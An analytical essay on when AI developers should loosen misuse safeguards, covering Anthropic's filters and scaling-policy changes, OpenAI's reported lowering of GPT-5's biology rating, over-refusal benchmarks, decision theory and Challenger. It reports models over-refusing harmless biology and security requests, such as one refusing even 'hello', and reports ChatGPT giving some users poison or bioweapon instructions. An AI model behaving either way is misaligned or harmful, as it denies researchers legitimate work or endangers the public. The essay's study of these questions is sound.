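Outside testing raised the same issue. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get working attacks on publicly documented flaws. It did not obtain a complete working exploit from the model alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic concluded that each of them consisted of help that its policy allows. If Anthropic is right, preventing them would have required stricter rules, not a better classifier.

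Customers had also given Anthropic a reason to block fewer requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Commercial pressure does not make the safety argument wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for numbers that support it. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable, and that model's filters still trigger more often.

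Anthropic has also widened access to the outputs of its strongest cybersecurity model, but not to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs, such as a security alert or a patch. An attacker who cannot talk to the model has little chance to steer it. This argument rests on the product's design and would have been equally strong as soon as the model was finished.

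### GPT-5's biology rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the rating as a precaution. As with ChatGPT agent, the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but it activated the corresponding safeguards.

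A developer that assigns a rating on suspicion should be willing to lower it. If later tests had shown that GPT-5 gave novices little help, OpenAI would have had good reason to lower the model's rating, and refusing would have made a temporary precaution permanent.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered the rating in the autumn of 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's findings, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and some had received instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, since this would hinder health researchers.

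OpenAI gave the Journal a general defence, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI said that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It added that most of the requests concerned poisons. It had banned the users involved, and said that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

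None of this explains the lower rating, and the grounds for it are unknown. It is also unclear whether OpenAI weakened any filter as a result, since a company can keep safeguards that a rating no longer requires.

The remark about health researchers suggests a concern with false positives. That would be a reason to make a filter more precise or to accept more risk, but a poor reason to lower a capability rating, because wrongly refusing health researchers does not make a model less able to help a novice.

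New test results would have been a proper reason to lower the rating, and OpenAI may have had some. The dangerous answers don't rule this out, because the baseline for High is 2021, and an accurate answer that anybody could have found in a library then provides no uplift. Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. But biology and terrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of them dangerously accurate. That should have made OpenAI more cautious about lowering the rating, since it was particularly worried about novices.

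A benign record is the least plausible explanation for relaxing the safeguards. The record was clean only in the sense that no attack came to light in these accounts. OpenAI knew that people were asking for this kind of help and that some were getting it. A few hundred people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and most were presumably not planning an attack, but with biological weapons the danger comes from the rare user who is.

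Outsiders could not have challenged the decision at the time. On 30 May 2026, more than half a year after the reported change, the introduction to the public system card still described gpt-5-thinking as High. System cards describe a model at launch, so the old wording does not contradict the Journal. But anyone who relied on the card would have believed that a precaution was in place after OpenAI had reportedly withdrawn it. The whole account comes from a newspaper report based partly on unnamed current and former employees. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the date of any change and the test results behind it.

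### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened a broader commitment in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, had included a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a rewritten policy dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

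The pledge restricted the company, so dropping it did not change which requests were allowed. Dropping it did, however, remove a commitment about what Anthropic would do if a model became dangerous before the filters were ready. Anthropic's condition about competitors is partly reasonable, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a company is also most tempted to go ahead with inadequate safeguards when the race is close, and that is when the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise.

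Good behaviour by users of earlier models would have been weak support for this change, because the pledge was about models that did not exist yet. According to the September system card, the current policy commits Anthropic to testing its models regularly against its thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. Publication lets outsiders object, but it does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

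## Why should experience be able to loosen safeguards as well as tighten them?

Developers have rarely cited a benign record when loosening a safeguard, but there is a good case that they should be able to. The case is based on how evidence works, the downsides of safeguards, and how people write rules they expect to be permanent.

### The symmetry of evidence

If a developer would treat a serious incident as a sign that its model is riskier than it thought, it has to treat the lack of one as a sign that the model is less risky. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

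P(misuse | no incident) = P(misuse) × P(no incident | misuse) ÷ P(no incident)

The vertical bar means "given". Misuse makes incidents more likely, so a quiet year is less likely if people are misusing the model than it is overall. The estimate on the left must therefore be lower than the developer's initial estimate.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people are seriously misusing its model. If they are, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody notices within a year, and if they aren't, there is nothing to notice. After a quiet year the estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. If the chance of noticing were only 2 per cent, it should fall to 19.7 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

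A developer that refuses to lower its risk estimate contradicts itself. Suppose its estimate is 20 per cent today, and it has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a problem within a year if one exists. There is then a 10 per cent chance of an incident, which would raise the estimate to 100 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of a quiet year, which should lower it to about 11. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20 per cent, the same as today's estimate. If the developer instead stays at 20 after a quiet year, the average becomes 28. It would then know today, before learning anything new, that its estimate will rise on average. If it trusts that forecast, it should already believe 28 per cent, and by the same reasoning a still higher number.

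The argument establishes only the direction of the change. Its size depends heavily on how likely anyone was to notice misuse, and where that chance is tiny, a year without observed misuse barely changes the estimate. The formula also applies only to a developer's beliefs, not its decisions. A developer can consistently lower its estimate to 19.7 per cent and keep every filter, or keep its filters at 11 per cent because the harm would be a pandemic. The record also comes from users who were subject to the safeguard, so it is better evidence about keeping the safeguard than about removing it.

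### How much harmless work safeguards block

A lower risk is a reason to loosen a safeguard only if the safeguard has a downside. A filter worth having when the risk is 20 per cent may not be worth having at 11 per cent, but nobody can tell without knowing what it blocks.

Complaints about absurd refusals are easy to find, and they show that such refusals happen, but not how often. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reported that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it refused everything the immunologist Derya Unutmaz typed, even "hello". He suspected that his chat history contained too much biology. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that after the model returned in July, users complained that it would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Complaints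 also leave out the losses nobody sees, for which Jang borrowed the term "invisible graveyards".

Several teams have tried to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described the same task but had different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Each model received each request five times, and a panel of other models judged whether it had refused. For the human proteins, which are about as harmless as targets in this work get, refusal rates ranged from zero to 91.5 per cent across models.

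The same test recorded a safeguard getting stricter. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 per cent of the requests about human proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent. Both refused every request about the riskiest targets, so the test showed no safety benefit from the added strictness, but it could not have shown one there because Opus 4.5 already scored 100 per cent. Opus 4.7 may be better at spotting disguised requests, which the test did not include. A model can also be fairly strict without being indiscriminate, since Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 per cent of the riskiest requests and only 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

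*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 new tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one hazardous task, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file reveals that it is toxic. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

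Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model began reasoning. The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "pathogen", which were common in the routine tasks but which the team had kept out of the hazardous ones. A filter like that blocks a lot of routine work and gives little protection against a careful attacker. But Wintermute and colleagues caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them. They and Weidener's team also work largely at companies that would presumably benefit from more permissive models.

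SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with no obvious interest of that kind, found much less over-blocking. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 144 harmless biology questions and 398 risky ones to 52 models. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Claude models, and even the most restrictive of those answered 76.3 per cent. The questions they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that 13 models given the same questions each answered at least 97 per cent of the harmless ones, but none was as strict on the risky ones as the strictest Claude models.

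Some models took both Weidener's test and Marshall's, and the comparison suggests who bears the cost.

| Model | Harmless protein-design tasks refused | Harmless biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less |

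Kimi's 91.5 per cent refusal rate is hard to believe, because Marshall and colleagues found that the same model refused fewer than 30 per cent of even the risky questions. The set-up of one of the tests may explain the gap. The GPT-5.5 results are more informative. The model answered nearly every harmless question but refused more than half of the harmless design tasks. Refusals of harmless requests seem to affect mainly working scientists, who are a small share of users but may lose the most valuable work.

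Automation makes mistaken refusals more damaging, because a refusal at any step can end the whole job. If an agent needs ten steps and the filter wrongly stops each one 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 40 per cent of harmless jobs will fail.

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting evasive answers as refusals, and 43.8 per cent of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation, but 13.7 per cent of the same requests when the researchers removed the mention. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The researchers also argue that the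 burden falls on defenders because attackers can use tools without safeguards, and this argument does not depend on the rates.

Strict safeguards may also push people towards less guarded systems. Marshall and colleagues found that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of their 398 risky questions, so an attacker whom Claude turns away can ask another model. They counted answers without checking whether they were correct, so the weaker model's help may be worth much less. They treat this "model shopping" as a reason for common minimum standards across developers, and their finding supports that conclusion at least as well as it supports loosening the strictest models' safeguards.

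None of this evidence measures how much users lose when models refuse. An estimate would have to combine the refusal rate on test questions with how often real users ask such questions and how much they lose each time the model declines. A student who rewords a question in ten seconds has lost almost nothing, while a laboratory that abandons a project may have lost a great deal. The developers have the traffic data and could publish estimates.

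A developer also may not have to accept more risk to make its safeguards less of a burden on harmless use. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on Marshall's risky questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. If Google could do that, a developer with an unpopular filter should probably try a better filter before it narrows what the filter is meant to block.

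### Why permanent rules start out weak

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a further argument, about how strict a rule can be when a developer first writes it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of Anthropic's August assessment of its own models, he wrote that if developers can never make their rules more lenient, "the rules have to never be strict".

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a one in ten chance that a feared misuse is real. If it is, a strict rule does 4 units of good a month after costs, and if it isn't, the rule wastes 1 unit a month. Over five years, a permanent rule has an expected benefit of 24 units and an expected loss of 54, so a sensible developer would not adopt it. If the developer can learn after three months that the rule is unnecessary and then drop it, the expected loss falls to 2.7 units while the expected benefit stays at 24, so starting strict is worthwhile.

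Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter it already hoped to narrow, which fits this reasoning. The company is unlikely to have chosen a filter that blocked questions about mitochondria if it had expected to keep that filter permanently.

People also oppose a restriction more strongly when they expect it to be permanent. In Cremieux's June guest essay, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist asked readers to imagine that every future model had to meet the restrictions Fable 5 had at launch. The essay is partisan, and Anthropic narrowed the filter by early August. Still, people who expect a restriction to outlast its purpose have good reason to fight it from the first day, even if they would have tolerated it for two months.

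Rigid rules can also distort the judgements that trigger them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly because the old version created perverse incentives. A company that must pause if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold has a strong motive to find that it hasn't. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, though that does not make it wrong. But letting outsiders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold would also address the problem, while keeping the rule as strict as before.

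The incentive argument is weakest where it assumes that three months are enough to learn whether a rule is needed. That may well be true of rules about images of public figures, but it is almost certainly false of rules about biological weapons, and a developer that relaxed those after three months without incident would be guessing. The option to relax a rule later is valuable only to the extent that the developer will know more by then.

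Mowshowitz does not want loosening to be easy either. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. He thinks the bar for changing a rule should be "a lot higher than it is", especially when a pending event prompts the change, and that companies should follow rules they have come to think foolish even when doing so is a real burden. If a developer can drop a strict rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the rule offers little protection when it is needed most. So his argument supports letting developers loosen rules, but only through a process that takes real effort.

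### Rules that pile up after scandals

The worry that rules are hard to remove is older than AI. *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's study of how American agencies enforce rules on matters such as workplace safety, describes a regulatory ratchet. After an accident or scandal, the public demands action, so officials write new rules and give inspectors less discretion. A long quiet period creates no similar demand to remove a rule. People blame officials who relax a rule if something then goes wrong, but rarely thank them for the trouble saved. Rules therefore accumulate, including many that make little sense in a particular factory or nursing home.

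Bardach and Kagan thought that inspectors who enforce every rule to the letter could damage safety as well as business. Managers become resentful, do the minimum, and stop volunteering information about problems. An AI developer that blocks harmless work could similarly lose the goodwill of the scientists whose help it needs to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

The ratchet fits AI developers less well than it fits agencies. Unlike agencies, developers lose customers when their rules are too strict, and they have loosened rules on images, politics and biology since 2025. The ratchet may fit governments that regulate AI better, which was the biologist's worry about Fable 5, but the US government lifted its restrictions on that model after 18 days.

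A rule written after a scandal may well have prevented the next one, so the fact that rules accumulate doesn't show that any particular rule is useless. Scheduled reviews would address the accumulation without assuming that it does. They would give officials an occasion to remove a rule, which a quiet period does not, and would leave them free to keep it.

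## Should loosening need stronger evidence than tightening?

A scheduled review gives a developer an occasion to remove a safeguard, but it doesn't determine how much evidence the developer needs. Many people feel that removing a filter should take more evidence than adding one, and they are often right. But the most obvious reason, the size of the feared harm, supports this view less than it seems to.

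### The break-even point

A developer that weighs costs against benefits should keep a safeguard as long as

p × e × L > C

Here p is the yearly chance of the harm without the safeguard, e is the fraction of that chance the safeguard removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including the harmless work it blocks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of a misuse that would do $10 billion of damage. The filter is worth keeping only if p, the annual chance of that misuse without the filter, is above 0.2 per cent, or one in 500.

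If the misuse would do $100 billion of damage, the break-even point drops to 0.02 per cent. A developer that starts out believing p is 1 per cent would then need enough evidence to cut its estimate by a factor of 50, rather than five, before removing the filter, and that may be more evidence than anyone has.

But the same 0.02 per cent threshold also applies to installing the filter, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the filter is already running. A large loss makes a developer more willing to add safeguards and less willing to drop them, but a developer that adds a filter when its estimate rises above the threshold should still remove it when the estimate falls below. Justifying a ratchet therefore requires some further reason to treat the two directions differently.

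### The value of waiting

The formula treats every year as a fresh choice, but some decisions can't be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be undeveloped. They showed that if development is irreversible and better information is expected, preserving the land for now has extra value, even for someone indifferent to risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

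The same reasoning applies to the $10 million filter. Suppose its developer thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of the $10 billion misuse, and an 85 per cent chance that it poses no risk. On average p is 0.15 per cent, just under the break-even point. Removing the filter would save $10 million a year and add $7.5 million in expected losses, so by the formula the developer should remove it. But suppose researchers will find out within a year whether the model is dangerous. The table compares the developer's options with keeping the filter for all ten years, ignoring interest.

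| Decision today | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Remove the filter for good | $25 million |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | $76.5 million |
| Remove it for a year, then decide | $79 million |

If the developer were never going to learn whether the model is dangerous, permanently removing the filter would be the right choice. If the answer will come in a year, waiting for it is worth three times as much as permanent removal today, because it avoids a 15 per cent chance of running a dangerous model without a filter for the following nine years. Permanent removal today is then better than waiting only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 2.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if no answer were coming.

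This argument holds only if the information arrives while the developer waits. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed this, and called it "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a model's capabilities, which researchers can test with every filter switched on. It is much less reasonable for users' behavior, because a developer can't easily find out what people would do with fewer restrictions until it loosens them for some users. In that case, a small trial would teach the developer more than waiting, which may teach it very little.

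The case for waiting is also weaker when harm builds up gradually. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods and learns more about the toxicity in between, with damage that depends on the total consumed. Dangerous answers from an AI model are similar in one respect, since people keep what they have learned.

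It may seem obvious that such a society should consume less now if it expects better science later. Gollier and colleagues found two effects that pull in opposite directions. Better information will help society to manage the future well, so it has less reason to hold back today. But the information may also be bad news, and a society that has already consumed a lot will be worse placed to deal with it. In their model the second effect can be relied on to win only if

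P > 2A

where A measures how much people dislike risk and P, called prudence, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. If v is the value people get from an amount x of consumption, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″. For the utility functions that economists use most often, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a constant called relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes γ < 1.

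Nobody knows whether γ is below 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, published estimates run from 0.1 to 100. If γ is exactly 1, the prospect of better science makes no difference to present consumption, and if it is above 1, that prospect is a reason to consume more now.

They then added irreversibility, so that society could not remove the toxin faster than it decays. When the condition held, this strengthened the case for caution. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, going from no learning to the fastest learning they tried cut present consumption from 10 units to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, so the net effect could be more caution or less. Even the favourable result holds only for certain families of preferences or simple kinds of risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution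 more widely than economists had recognised, but finds an exception when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

So the economic case for waiting is strong for a single irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights, provided that useful information is coming. It doesn't support a general rule that developers should wait whenever they are uncertain.

### Whether a developer can undo a loosening

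Most loosening can be undone, unlike publishing weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch a filter back on, and xAI took only about two weeks to restrict Grok's image editing. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty does not affect when to make a fully reversible investment. The table above fits this, since the best of the three options is to remove the filter for a year and then decide. If a loosening is fully reversible, waiting has no value and the break-even formula is enough.

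A developer that restores a filter on biological weapons questions can't take back the answers the model has already given. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, a tenth of the yearly danger remains after the filter returns, because some people have kept what they learned. Removing the filter for a year is then worth about $72 million over the ten years, and waiting is the better choice again. Waiting becomes better once the remaining danger exceeds only about 4 per cent. That threshold depends on the invented figures, but the example shows that a loosening can be almost entirely reversible and still be worth postponing.

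The developer also has to notice quickly that something is wrong. Being able to switch a filter back on within an hour helps little if it takes three years to discover that the filter was needed.

Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies because a filter held up research on a drug. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who noted that a society can't instantly recover the money it spent on pollution controls if it later learns that the pollution is fairly harmless. In his model, this makes precaution the wrong policy.

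The reply is right that these losses count in full, and developers that leave them out of C will keep filters for too long. The patient's death is permanent and adds to the harm of waiting, but the decision to wait is still reversible, because the developer can remove the filter next year. Publishing the weights, by contrast, permanently ends the developer's ability to protect anyone with a filter. Waiting comes closer to being irreversible if the delay permanently ends something, for example if a laboratory dissolves its team.

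### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The calculations so far assume that developers read the evidence correctly, but organisations often misread it after a run of good luck. The standard example is NASA's space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The accident happened because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Motherboard recounts that NASA managers had known since 1977 that the rings sealed poorly in the cold, and that engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches. The shuttle had flown 24 missions before the accident, and none of the damage had caused a disaster.

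The physicist Richard Feynman described how NASA interpreted this experience in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. Officials often treated having flown with a risk before as a reason to fly with it again, and the standards for approving a flight gradually slackened. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had not failed until someone cut it one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

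He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in a similar way. NASA had originally seemed to follow a civil aviation rule that let an engine fly for half as long as two samples had run without failure. Under that rule, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at the running time of the earliest cracks and counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed. An AI developer could improve its record in the same way by narrowing what it counts as misuse. False positives on Claude Fable 5.1 fell partly because Anthropic changed what was forbidden, although it announced that change.

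Feynman also reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights could not show who was right, but a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed.

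The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the people involved had accepted one small departure from the design after another, without knowingly breaking the rules, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed ordinary. *Lessons, opportunities from NASA* (Hoske, 2013) reports that Mike Mullane, a former shuttle astronaut, also blamed normalisation of deviance for the disaster when he spoke to engineers.

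Challenger is famous because it ended badly, while cases where an organisation relaxed a standard without consequences get little attention. Challenger therefore can't show how often relaxation goes wrong. NASA also had a warning in the damaged seals, so its record was not benign. The closest parallel among AI developers is OpenAI's reported decision to lower GPT-5's biology rating after some users had received instructions for making weapons or poisons. A developer that searches and finds no such warnings is in a different position from NASA, although it may just have searched badly.

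### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations handle risk, tested whether individuals make NASA's mistake. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure, or failed, with each participant reading only one version. The manager got similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and significantly different ones for the failure. Participants were judging the manager by the outcome, even when luck had decided it.

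Dillon and Tinsley then looked at people's own decisions. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures but gave only some people an extra paragraph about near misses. Across this second set of studies, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that good reasoning probably didn't explain why people took more risk after surviving a danger. Survival can be evidence that a danger is smaller than it seemed, but people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule takes more risk only to the extent that this estimate falls, and these people took more risk than that.

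How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people with varying expertise to make decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

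Something similar happens outside experiments. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents whose homes had suffered little damage tended to conclude that later shocks would also do little harm.

A user who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot and never acts on them is a near miss for the developer. Its staff could record the case as "no attack occurred" or as "one step short of an attack", and Tinsley and colleagues' results suggest that the wording would affect what the company does next. Their experiments do not show how strong this bias would be in a company that employs people to look for misuse. The bias may also be curable. A study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, reported in Design World, found that the agency recognised near misses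 when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. An organisation that handles near misses well needs less correction for the bias than one that counts them as successes.

### Commercial pressure

The people who judge whether a safeguard is still necessary usually work for the company that loses customers because of it. Gollier and Treich (2003) argued that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. A cautious AI developer loses sales, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have been a victim. Suppose a developer would bear only $1 billion of a $10 billion loss but the whole $10 million cost of the filter. Its private break-even point is then 2 per cent a year, ten times the right level for society.

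This pressure works against both adding and keeping safeguards, so it doesn't yet explain why loosening should be harder. One explanation is how often developers reconsider a safeguard. People inside and outside the company will probably keep complaining about an unpopular filter, so managers will keep reconsidering it. Suppose they review it every quarter, and each review has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the filter is unnecessary. Over two years, the chance of at least one such error is about 57 per cent. If the company removes the filter after the first error and then stops reviewing the decision, mistaken removals will accumulate. It could correct for this by requiring more evidence at each review, or by reviewing removed filters just as often.

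Gollier and colleagues suggested, as a topic for further research, that the precautionary principle might protect society from opportunistic decision-makers it can't monitor well. Requiring stronger evidence for loosening safeguards than for tightening them would offer the same kind of protection, but it is a crude substitute for having someone other than the decision-maker check the evidence.

### A higher bar and an absolute ban

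None of these arguments supports a ban on loosening. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm (1988)* argues that a company building capacity it can't get rid of should count the lost option to wait as part of the cost. The company should then build much less than it would if it could reverse the investment, but it should still build something. Similarly, the developer in the filter example should require the chance of danger to be below 2.4 per cent, instead of 20 per cent, before removing the filter for good. That standard is much stricter, but good enough evidence could still meet it.

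Under a strict ratchet, no evidence could justify loosening a safeguard. The break-even formula gives that result only if the safeguard has no drawbacks or the loss is infinite. Safeguards do have drawbacks. And because no filter stops every attempt, a developer that treated the loss as infinite could not release the model while any risk remained.

A better defence of the ban is that nobody can argue a company out of a rule that has no exceptions. If the people who judge the evidence are untrustworthy enough, a crude rule may do less damage than their judgement. This argument has some force for an act such as publishing the weights of a model that could help cause a pandemic, because a single wrong decision could not be reversed.

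But if the ban covered every safeguard, it would face Mowshowitz's objection that developers avoid strict rules they can never relax. Installing a filter would itself become irreversible, so the value of waiting before an irreversible step would count against tightening.

How much more evidence loosening should need than tightening depends on the harm. Mistakes in a rule about pictures of public figures are quickly noticed and easy to reverse, so a developer needs little more evidence to loosen that rule than to tighten it. Cyberattacks are a less clear case because the damage can be severe and permanent, but defenders can often repair the flaw that an attack exploits, which makes the attack much less useful. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon doesn't lose its usefulness in this way, so loosening safeguards on it should need the strongest evidence.

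## How much does a period without incidents prove?

Loosening a safeguard against biological weapons should require very strong evidence, but a developer usually has only a period of months in which nobody noticed an attack. How much that period proves depends mostly on how often the harm would have occurred if the fear had been justified. A week without incidents can be long enough to settle a question about a common harm, but even a decade may be too short for a rare disaster.

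### The rule of three

Doctors had to interpret records with no bad outcomes long before AI developers did. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, gives a shortcut known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

The derivation takes two lines. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

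(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a death can exclude only death rates above about 3 per cent, and a rate just below that would be alarming for many routine procedures.

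The bound means that if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower. The rule also makes four assumptions that are doubtful for AI misuse: that every trial carries the same probability, that trials don't influence one another, that somebody would notice every event, and that future trials will resemble past ones.

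Adding the bounds together can also be misleading. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 conversations for ten kinds of misuse and finds none. The bound for each kind is 0.3 per cent, so the sum for all ten is 3 per cent. But none of the 1,000 conversations contained misuse of any kind, so the bound for the total should also be 0.3 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule partly because its overestimates add up in this way.

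### A common harm and a rare disaster

The rule works very well for harms that would be frequent. Suppose a developer fears that 1 in 10,000 conversations with its image generator will produce a degrading picture of a real person. It fully checks a million conversations and finds no such picture. At the feared rate, there should have been about 100, and the chance of seeing none would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Even someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure of that rate would have to abandon the belief.

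By the rule of three, the developer needed only 30,000 conversations without an incident, rather than a million, to lower the upper bound on the incident rate to 1 in 10,000. A popular chatbot probably handles that many in minutes.

Suppose a model will lead to disasters, such as biological attacks carried out with its help, at one of two average rates. The rate is either 0.1 a year (one every ten years) or 0.001 a year (one every thousand years), and the developer considers the two equally likely.

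At a rate of r a year, the chance of t years without a disaster is e^(−rt). One clean year therefore had a 90.5 per cent chance of happening at the higher rate and a 99.9 per cent chance at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate falls to

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.999) ≈ 47.5 per cent

The table continues the calculation.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the rate is 0.1 a year |
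|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 42.6% |
| 10 | 27.1% |
| 30 | 4.9% |

Although the two possible rates differ by a factor of 100, it takes about 30 years without an incident to become 95 per cent sure that the lower one is right. Starting from different odds doesn't help much, because each clean year reduces the odds of the higher rate by about 9 per cent. A developer that initially gave the higher rate a 10 per cent probability would give it about 9.1 per cent after one clean year.

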